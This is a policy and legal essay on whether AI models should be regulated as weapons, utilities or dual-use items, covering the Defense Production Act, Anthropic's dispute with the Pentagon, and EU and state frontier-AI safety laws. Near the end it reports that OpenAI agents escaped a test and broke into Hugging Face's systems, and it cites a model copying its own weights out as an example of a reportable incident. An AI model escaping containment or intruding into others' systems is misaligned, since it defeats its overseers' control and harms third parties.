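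If AI models were on the Munitions List, an AI developer might behave much like the magnet company, since a small firm that adapts someone else's model would find it hard to tell whether its version was a munition. The developer could also lose customers much faster than a satellite maker, because satellites take two or three years to build and launch.

In other ways satellites are a poor guide to AI models. About five companies dominated the market for large communications satellites, each satellite cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a buyer could not copy one. Advanced chips are more like satellites, because few companies can make them and officials can require a licence for each shipment.

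### Broadband

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. A telecommunications service sends a customer's information from one place to another without changing it, as a telephone line does. An information service lets customers do things such as store, retrieve or process information. Of the two kinds of provider, only telecommunications providers are common carriers under the Act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has repeatedly moved broadband from one category to the other.

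| Year | FCC decision | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Cable internet is an information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 |
| 2015 | Broadband is a telecommunications service | Appeals court in Washington upheld it in 2016 |
| 2018 | Broadband is an information service | The same court upheld the classification in 2019 |
| 2024 | Broadband is a telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down in January 2025 |

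The FCC wanted to classify internet providers as common carriers mainly so that it could impose net neutrality, a ban on providers blocking or slowing lawful websites and services. It had tried to impose similar rules in 2010 without changing the category, but an appeals court had ruled that it couldn't.

The Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) notes that the 2024 order waived most of the category's usual duties, including price regulation and published tariffs, so broadband companies would have been common carriers that set their own prices. An agency with such waiver power can choose a category to impose one of its duties and drop many of the others.

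Opponents of the 2015 order predicted that it would discourage investment. In 2017 George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a think tank critical of the rules, estimated that the threat of common-carrier status had already reduced investment by $30 billion to $40 billion a year since 2011. His estimate depends on an assumption, based on other industries, about what broadband companies would otherwise have spent. Annual industry investment, as reported by the trade association USTelecom, stayed between roughly $70 billion and $80 billion from 2014 to 2019, a period that included both reclassifications.

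Those totals make a collapse in investment hard to believe but can't rule out a smaller effect. A 2022 study of developed countries by Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues found that net-neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks by more than a fifth. This result deserves some weight, although the rules varied by country and most were not American.

Many supporters of net neutrality also feared the worst when the FCC abandoned the rules, expecting providers to block websites or charge extra for fast access to popular ones. Widespread blocking did not follow. Researchers led by David Choffnes at Northeastern University did find American mobile carriers slowing video from services such as YouTube and Netflix, but some had started while the rules were still in force.

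Providers may also have held back because states replaced the federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) lists California, Washington and New York among the states with their own net-neutrality measures. It explains that the FCC can't override state broadband rules if broadband is an information service, because that classification gives the FCC too little authority over broadband.

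The FCC's hands-off classification had made it easier for a state to control prices, and New York went further than the FCC had. The state required providers to offer poor households basic broadband for $15 a month, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2024. AT&T stopped selling its wireless home internet service there when the law took effect in January 2025.

Broadband's history suggests that a light version of utility status would not stop companies from investing in AI. It provides very little evidence about full price regulation, which the FCC never tried on broadband. Many homes have only one or two good broadband providers because someone has to lay a cable to each house, while a business can choose among several AI laboratories. Net neutrality was also about fair access to harmless services, so its record can't show whether a duty to serve would weaken a laboratory's safeguards.

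### What the courts now require of an agency

Broadband could change category so often because the 1996 definitions were ambiguous and, under *Chevron* deference, judges accepted opposite readings from different administrations. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). It told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they should still give an agency's opinion some "respect", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*.

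The Sixth Circuit applied this rule and held that broadband is an information service under the best reading of the Act. Broadband lets customers retrieve data from other companies' computers, and the Act's definition covers any service offering that "capability".

An FCC order making AI laboratories common carriers would have an even weaker legal basis, because a telecommunications service has to deliver the customer's message unchanged, whereas a chatbot writes a new one. The Act's definition of an information service covers "generating" and "transforming" information, which fairly describes what a chatbot does. The FCC would also have to argue against its own 2024 order, which listed cloud computing and machine learning among the things that information services provide.

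*Loper Bright* left earlier rulings in place, but only for the specific agency actions that courts had upheld. The Congressional Research Service concludes that those rulings don't protect a new order, even if it uses a legal theory that courts accepted before. No court has upheld an order treating AI as a utility, so an agency issuing one would have no earlier ruling to rely on.

An agency's past practice can also count against it. The FCC had treated internet access as an information service for almost 20 years after the 1996 Act, and the Sixth Circuit gave weight to that history. By the same reasoning, Commerce's three advisory opinions on cloud software would hurt its case if it again claimed that using a model is an export.

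The major-questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress, is a separate obstacle. Courts are more likely to apply it when an agency claims a power it has newly found in an old statute. In August 2024 a Sixth Circuit panel suspended the broadband order partly because it thought the doctrine probably applied. In the final ruling, the judges found the statute clear enough to decide the case without the doctrine.

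The Supreme Court's latest major ruling on presidential economic power shows that the justices disagree about the doctrine. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), they held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains how the votes divided:

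- Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major-questions doctrine. They refused to exempt this foreign-affairs statute from it, because the power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress.
- Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way and saw no need for the doctrine.
- Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented and would not extend the doctrine to foreign-affairs statutes.

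A laboratory challenging an export order therefore can't count on a majority to apply the doctrine. Three justices would probably exempt such an order from it, and the Roberts group's reasoning relied heavily on taxation, which an export control doesn't involve. The laboratory would do better to argue from the wording of the law. If the EAR's definition of a "release" doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, the laboratory can win without the doctrine, and that argument could appeal to Kagan's group as well as to some of the justices who favor the doctrine.

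A laboratory may struggle to use *Loper Bright* to challenge an export classification. The case interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the relevant parts of that law, including the section on which *Loper Bright* rests. A laboratory could still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its powers, but judges usually require a more obvious error in such cases. The bar on judicial review of Munitions List entries is even stricter.

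Recent court rulings have made it much harder for an agency to treat AI as a utility than as a weapon or a dual-use item. This has little to do with which category suits AI better. A president who wanted to act without Congress would have good legal reasons to choose export law, even if the real concern was how an AI lab treated its American customers.

Congress can avoid most of these problems by naming the technology in a statute, as it did with satellites in 1998. But a statute is hard to undo. The State and Defense departments concluded in 2011 that most commercial communications satellites no longer needed to be controlled as munitions, yet the satellites stayed on the munitions list for another three and a half years. AI releases have recently come so quickly that a law naming particular models or abilities could be badly out of date long before Congress amended it.

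## How far the government can compel an AI laboratory

Several statutes let the government give orders to a company without deciding whether its product is a weapon or a utility. The broadest is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude to the military without the company's normal usage limits. Three days later he instead declared Anthropic a security risk and tried to cut it off from every company that works for the military.

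### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president can use most of the Act's powers only to promote "national defense", but the Act defines that term broadly. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress added space in 1970, energy in 1980 and critical infrastructure in 2003. Presidents have used the Act for submarine parts, but also for fire hoses and infant formula. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, law professor Farber (2026) points out that the Act's text makes even renewable energy a defence priority. Grabow objects that the definition keeps expanding. A laboratory whose model the military uses, or whose model can break into company networks, could hardly argue that it falls outside the definition.

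Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done more than 50 times. A few sections are permanent, including the one on voluntary agreements between competitors. An earlier extension ran only to September 30, 2026, but on October 8 Trump announced up to $150 million of DPA money for oil refineries, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). This strongly suggests the Act was still in force, though its new end date is unclear.

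**Priority orders.** The president can require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. Commerce Department regulations grade these "rated" orders DX or DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of ordinary business. If the Army placed a rated order with a laboratory short of chips, the laboratory would have to serve the Army before its commercial customers. The Defense Production Act would protect the laboratory if those customers sued over the delay. Wilful refusal can bring a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is small for a large laboratory, but the government can also ask a judge to order compliance.

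Presidents have used the Act to help private buyers too. In January 2001 President Clinton used it to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility that had stopped paying them.

A company can refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, if the company doesn't supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and hasn't sold it in the past two years. The last ground could protect a model that a laboratory uses internally and has never released. But the regulations let Commerce override these grounds. A company must also reject a delivery date it can't meet and offer the earliest date it can.

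**Allocation.** The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing real hardship in that market. Advanced chips might meet this test. A trained model is harder to call scarce, because a laboratory can copy the weights at almost no cost. An order reserving some of a cloud company's chips for defense work would be easier to justify than one rationing access to a model.

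**Funding.** The government can offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and other support to expand production that national defense requires. It could help pay for a secure data centre this way. This part of the Act is the least coercive, because a company that dislikes the conditions can turn down the money.

The government can compel companies to provide information by demanding reports, issuing subpoenas and inspecting records. BIS, the export-control bureau, used this power to make satellite companies answer a survey for its 2014 assessment of their industry. In 2011 the Obama administration used it to make telephone and internet companies disclose the foreign-made equipment in their networks.

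The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the same power. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finished it when Trump rescinded the order.

Critics of the order objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure scarce materials such as steel and aluminium, not to supervise a thriving software industry. This objection is strong against allocating AI models but weaker against demands for information, because the section authorising those demands isn't limited to scarce goods. The information must, however, help the government administer the Act. A survey of whether the military can get secure models would easily qualify, but a permanent duty to report safety tests on consumer chatbots is harder to justify.

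Competitors that cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement get a defence against antitrust suits. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programmes. Trump made a finding in almost those words in a June 11, 2026 memorandum on munitions and supply chains, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. AI laboratories could use such an agreement to share details of attacks on their models, or perhaps to delay a dangerous release together. The government can't force a laboratory to join, but laboratories have good reason to want the protection because of the antitrust suit accusing four AI companies of conspiring to slow development.

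### Could an order remove a laboratory's limits on use?

No court has decided whether a priority order can make a laboratory supply its model without the usual limits. The answer may depend on whether those limits are in the contract or in the model itself.

The usage limits in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military was using the model. An order to remove them would have required Anthropic to supply the same weights under a contract with a few sentences deleted, so the company could not easily have argued that it didn't supply the item.

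Anthropic could instead have relied on its regular terms of sale as a ground for refusal. If every military customer accepts a ban on autonomous weapons, the ban looks like a regular term. Anthropic could add that a priority order changes whom a company serves first, and does not let the buyer rewrite the contract. The government would reply that "terms of sale" means matters such as price and payment, and that the Commerce Department can override this ground for refusal anyway. It could also argue that the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept orders he considers necessary for national defense, which arguably include an order for a model without restrictions.

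Ordering a laboratory to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests would be a much bigger demand, because the laboratory would have to make something it doesn't sell. The Act covers any company that the president finds capable of filling an order. In 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had never sold, although it had already agreed to work on them. The laboratory could also object that the order compelled it to speak. The Act excludes employment contracts, so officials could not order individual researchers to do the work.

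Under *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what the Act means. They would probably uphold an order for an existing model on its existing terms, and probably reject an order to train a different one. An order to delete contractual limits is harder to predict, but judges might uphold it in wartime.

Once the military holds a copy of the weights, it could also simply break the contract. The laboratory could then probably sue only for money, because courts rarely order the federal government to honour a contract. The laboratory's main leverage is that it can refuse to supply the next model. This leverage is considerable because frontier models go out of date within months, but a successful DPA order would remove it.

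### From contract terms to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California later set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two sides agreed on most of that history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the military version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

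That autumn the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract.

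Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, as Lin later observed, because using the DPA treats Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treats it as a danger.

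Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Defense Department to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with Anthropic. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat.

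Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against the company, emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 Act in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in California.

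| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California | Blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act |
| August 27 | Northern District of California | Ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act by two votes to one |

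The March injunction did not oblige the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon had told its staff on March 5 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and in September it confirmed that it had stopped using them, including in Maven, its AI-enabled targeting system.

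### Why the two courts disagreed

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic with systems that soldiers depend on. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei had told the department the company had no objection to it.

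Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on military systems, and that the department and its contractors test each new model before using it. The government did not rebut this. By the summer, the government's lawyers had switched to arguing that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a future version, and they conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

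Lin found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The section concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, such as explaining to Congress which less drastic measures he had considered. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with the company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and Lin accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

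Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another company, which the Pentagon was always free to do, but a much weaker reason to call the supplier a potential saboteur.

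The D.C. Circuit interpreted a different statute, the 2018 Act, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, read "manipulate" to include skilful control without any bad motive, and "deny" to include declining to allow something. On this reading, Anthropic's reasons for its conduct did not matter. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, so its disagreement with Lin goes beyond the wording of the two statutes.

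Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was targeting deceptive acts by people trying to subvert government systems. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, fears the ruling's effect on ordinary software licences. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that records of congressional debates also contradict the majority.

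Henderson has the better reading. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious tampering, and a contract term that both sides can read resembles neither. The majority fairly points out that Congress left out the word "adversary" in 2018, so the later statute probably covers more people, but not necessarily more kinds of conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box. Both descriptions fit every laboratory's models, including those the Pentagon still buys.

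On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree, because the full court has reversed panel rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, according to Anthropic's D.C. Circuit brief (2026).

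A supply-chain designation can't force a laboratory to supply anything, but it can put pressure on the laboratory by threatening its other business. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Most of the pressure came from Hegseth's ban on contractors, which the government could not defend in court. The narrower exclusion that survives takes away a company's Pentagon work, and a laboratory with many commercial customers could probably do without that. A small company that sells mainly to the military might have to accept whatever terms the government offers.

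### Emergency powers over communications

A utility label could give the president powers that the DPA does not. When the United States is at war, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president order any carrier covered by the Act to give priority to communications essential to national defense. A carrier that obeys is exempt from the usual penalties for favoring one customer over another.

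If Congress made AI laboratories common carriers under this Act, a wartime president could put the military's requests to a model ahead of everyone else's. The section does not specify that Congress must have declared the war, so a president might try to use it in an undeclared conflict like the one with Iran. Priority only affects who is served first, so it would not oblige the laboratory to remove its safeguards, though a utility's ordinary duty to serve might do more to weaken them.

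Another part of section 706 is harsher and doesn't depend on carrier status. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president can close any "facility or station for wire communication", or let a government department use or control it with just compensation. Congress added this power in 1942 with telephone and telegraph lines in mind. The Act's definition of wire communication includes services incidental to transmitting messages, and a government lawyer might argue that it covers a data centre. A laboratory would reply that its computers mostly process information rather than transmit it. The president might not need to win that argument, because closing the cables into a data centre would also cut off its customers.

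A utility statute written specially for AI would not make section 706 apply unless Congress said so, but it might contain its own emergency powers, as electricity law does. In May 2025 the Energy Department used the emergency powers in electricity law to keep a Michigan coal plant running just before its owner was due to close it. A similar rule for AI could stop a laboratory from withdrawing a model that officials thought the country needed, even if the laboratory wanted to withdraw it for safety reasons.

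### Which powers depend on the category

| Power | What the government needs | Does it depend on the category? |
|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders and demands for information | A link to national defense | No |
| DPA control of the civilian market | A finding that the material is scarce and essential | No |
| Supply-chain exclusion | A risk to covered government technology | No |
| Ending or refusing a contract | A decision to buy elsewhere, within procurement rules | No |
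| Export licence requirement | An item or end use covered by the ITAR or EAR | Yes |
| Wartime priority over communications | A carrier under the Communications Act | Yes |
| Closing or controlling wire facilities | A proclaimed state or threat of war | No, but the facility must be for wire communication |

Putting a model on the Munitions List would do little to help the Pentagon obtain it, because the law behind the list does not require an American company to sell to its own military. A listing would help show a link to national defense under the Defense Production Act (DPA), but that link is already easy to show. Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology would not protect a laboratory from a DPA order, since presidents have used the Act for civilian goods such as baby formula.

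A laboratory that wants protection from compulsion would do better to ask Congress to amend the DPA than to argue about how AI is classified. Congress could specify whether a priority order can override a supplier's published limits on use, and it has regular chances to do so because most of the Act expires unless renewed.

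## Which safety duties each category brings

The Defense Production Act gives the government ways to obtain an AI model but doesn't require anyone to check whether the model is safe, so a laboratory could fill an order under the Act with a model it had barely tested. Most weapons and utility law doesn't require a safety check either. The safety duties for frontier models come mainly from recent laws written for such models, one in the European Union and three in American states.

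### What weapons law leaves out

Officials deciding on an arms-export licence look at who will receive the munition and what the buyer will do with it. They don't ask the maker to prove that it works properly or fails safely. If the Munitions List covered a model, its developer could go to prison for wilfully sending the weights to Denmark without a licence, but would break no arms-export rule by selling an untested version to a company in Ohio. Dual-use controls have the same gap. Even ECCN 4E091, the short-lived list entry for model weights, restricted where the weights could go without setting any standard for how the model behaved.

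Weapons law helps protect model weights against theft, because a developer that must keep foreigners from accessing its weights has to secure them. Export officials can also negotiate safety commitments. In June 2026, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic promised to let the government test major new models before release. But that promise covers only Anthropic, and no regulation specifies which tests a model must pass.

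An army that buys an AI model may test it thoroughly. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, for example, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. But this duty falls on the department's own officials, so it does little to protect an AI lab's civilian customers.

Noah Smith's comparison with guns is no more promising, because an AI law closely modelled on gun law could leave developers with fewer safety duties than they have now. Federal gun law mostly regulates who may sell and buy guns. Congress has kept the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating firearms, so the federal government cannot order the recall of a dangerous rifle as it can for a dangerous household appliance. A 2005 statute also shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

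In Europe, the weapon label can remove safety duties. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a laboratory that sells the same model to hospitals and armies keeps its duties under the Act. If it builds a separate system for an army alone, that army's government decides what tests the system needs. The Act would apply if a police force later adopted the system for ordinary law enforcement.

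### Reliability standards and operating licences

Utility law provides more safety duties. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory for the power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a non-profit body that draws heavily on the industry's engineers, drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back. The standards include trimming trees near power lines, training control-room staff and protecting control computers from hackers. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

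The power grid's regulatory arrangement might suit AI, because the people who understand the technology would write the rules and a public agency could enforce them. Standards for staff training and computer security would carry over fairly easily. But reliability standards exist to keep the service running, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 expressly gives the regulators no power to set standards for the "safety of electric facilities or services". An AI laboratory sometimes has to switch off a dangerous model, and under a rule copied from the power grid, that could count as an outage.

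Nuclear power plants face much stricter rules. Before a plant can run, its owner must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the public will have adequate protection. The licence limits how the plant operates, inspectors work at the site permanently, and the commission can order a shutdown. These duties come from the Atomic Energy Act. The state commission that regulates the plant's prices has no authority over radiation safety, so classifying AI as a utility would not by itself require anything like a nuclear licence.

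A licence of this kind can also take years to obtain. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 to build and run two more reactors and received their licences in February 2012. Several newer generations would have replaced a frontier model by then. Engineers can calculate fairly well what happens in a reactor when a pump fails, but nobody can yet predict a large model's failures in this way. An AI licensing agency would therefore have to rely on tests, which only reveal the problems that evaluators think to look for.

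### Europe's duties for the largest models

The EU AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose AI model some paperwork. The provider must document the model, help companies that build on it to understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
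- They must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to things like public health or security across the EU.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception, but has to make the case itself.

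The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and a company that rejects it must show the Commission that it complies with the Act another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

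The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

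Providers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model. More generally, the Act relies on manufacturers to declare that their own products comply. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this with the Great American AI Act, a US draft that would require independent third-party assessment. It also notes that general-purpose AI models have their own chapter in the European law because they don't fit its product-based framework.

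### Three state laws, and the attack that one of them missed

After California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, state legislators shifted from making developers liable for harm to making them disclose how they address it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. Newsom signed the first such law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the law's definition of that risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage. Deaths also count, but harm from the federal government's lawful activities does not, so California's law, like the EU's, excludes much military use.

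Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains SB 53 as a response to two risks: legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, and uses the disclosures to check their claims and learn what later laws should require. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

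The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker version that is close to California's law, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with SB 315. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three state laws very similar except that Illinois requires outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes these as yearly checks by an independent third party on whether the developer has complied.

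| Law | Compute line | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | 10^25 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

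Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A laboratory could hardly write one safety framework for Illinois and another for Texas, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws a de facto national standard.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's computers. The attack was the first serious test of SB 53, but the law did not cover it, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the statute, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents didn't physically hurt anyone.

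In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). When the state sued in November, it still had to rely on its older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

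The obvious fix is to delete the bodily injury requirement. California would then have to decide how serious a loss of control must be before it has to be reported, since some of OpenAI's other incidents may have been trivial. I think a sensible rule would cover any case in which a model gets into someone else's system.

### Just under the American line

Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in revenue releases a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. That is five times the European threshold, so the laboratory must notify the Commission and take on all four systemic-risk duties. But it is half the American threshold, so California doesn't require the laboratory to report the release or cover the model in its published framework. If the laboratory has never begun training a model above 10^26, SB 53's duties for frontier developers don't apply to it, despite its revenue.

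The total depends on what one counts. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for its successes. SB 53 counts the computing used in this stage. Suppose the laboratory spends another 3 × 10^25 operations on it, and a further 3 × 10^25 having an older model write practice problems for the new one. The total is 8 × 10^25 without the practice problems, which is too low for the American laws to apply, and 1.1 × 10^26 with them, which is high enough. The Commission's guidelines generally count computing used to generate training data, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several similar questions, such as whether to count a training run that crashed and had to restart, or the computing used by a model that keeps learning after its release.

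On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records, and that Kaplan credits better algorithms. SB 53's duties for individual models therefore don't apply to most of the year's Claude models, though Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had ever started training a model above 10^26. Kaplan's statement doesn't show how many of the models are also below the European threshold of 10^25.

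A lower threshold would catch more of these models today, but better algorithms would eventually let similar models stay below it too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss instead. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower loss is better. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would commit not to cross agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

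Loss is a better measure than a count of operations because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But it misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The test settings varied, so small differences mean little, but this 12-point gap is evidence against using loss alone.

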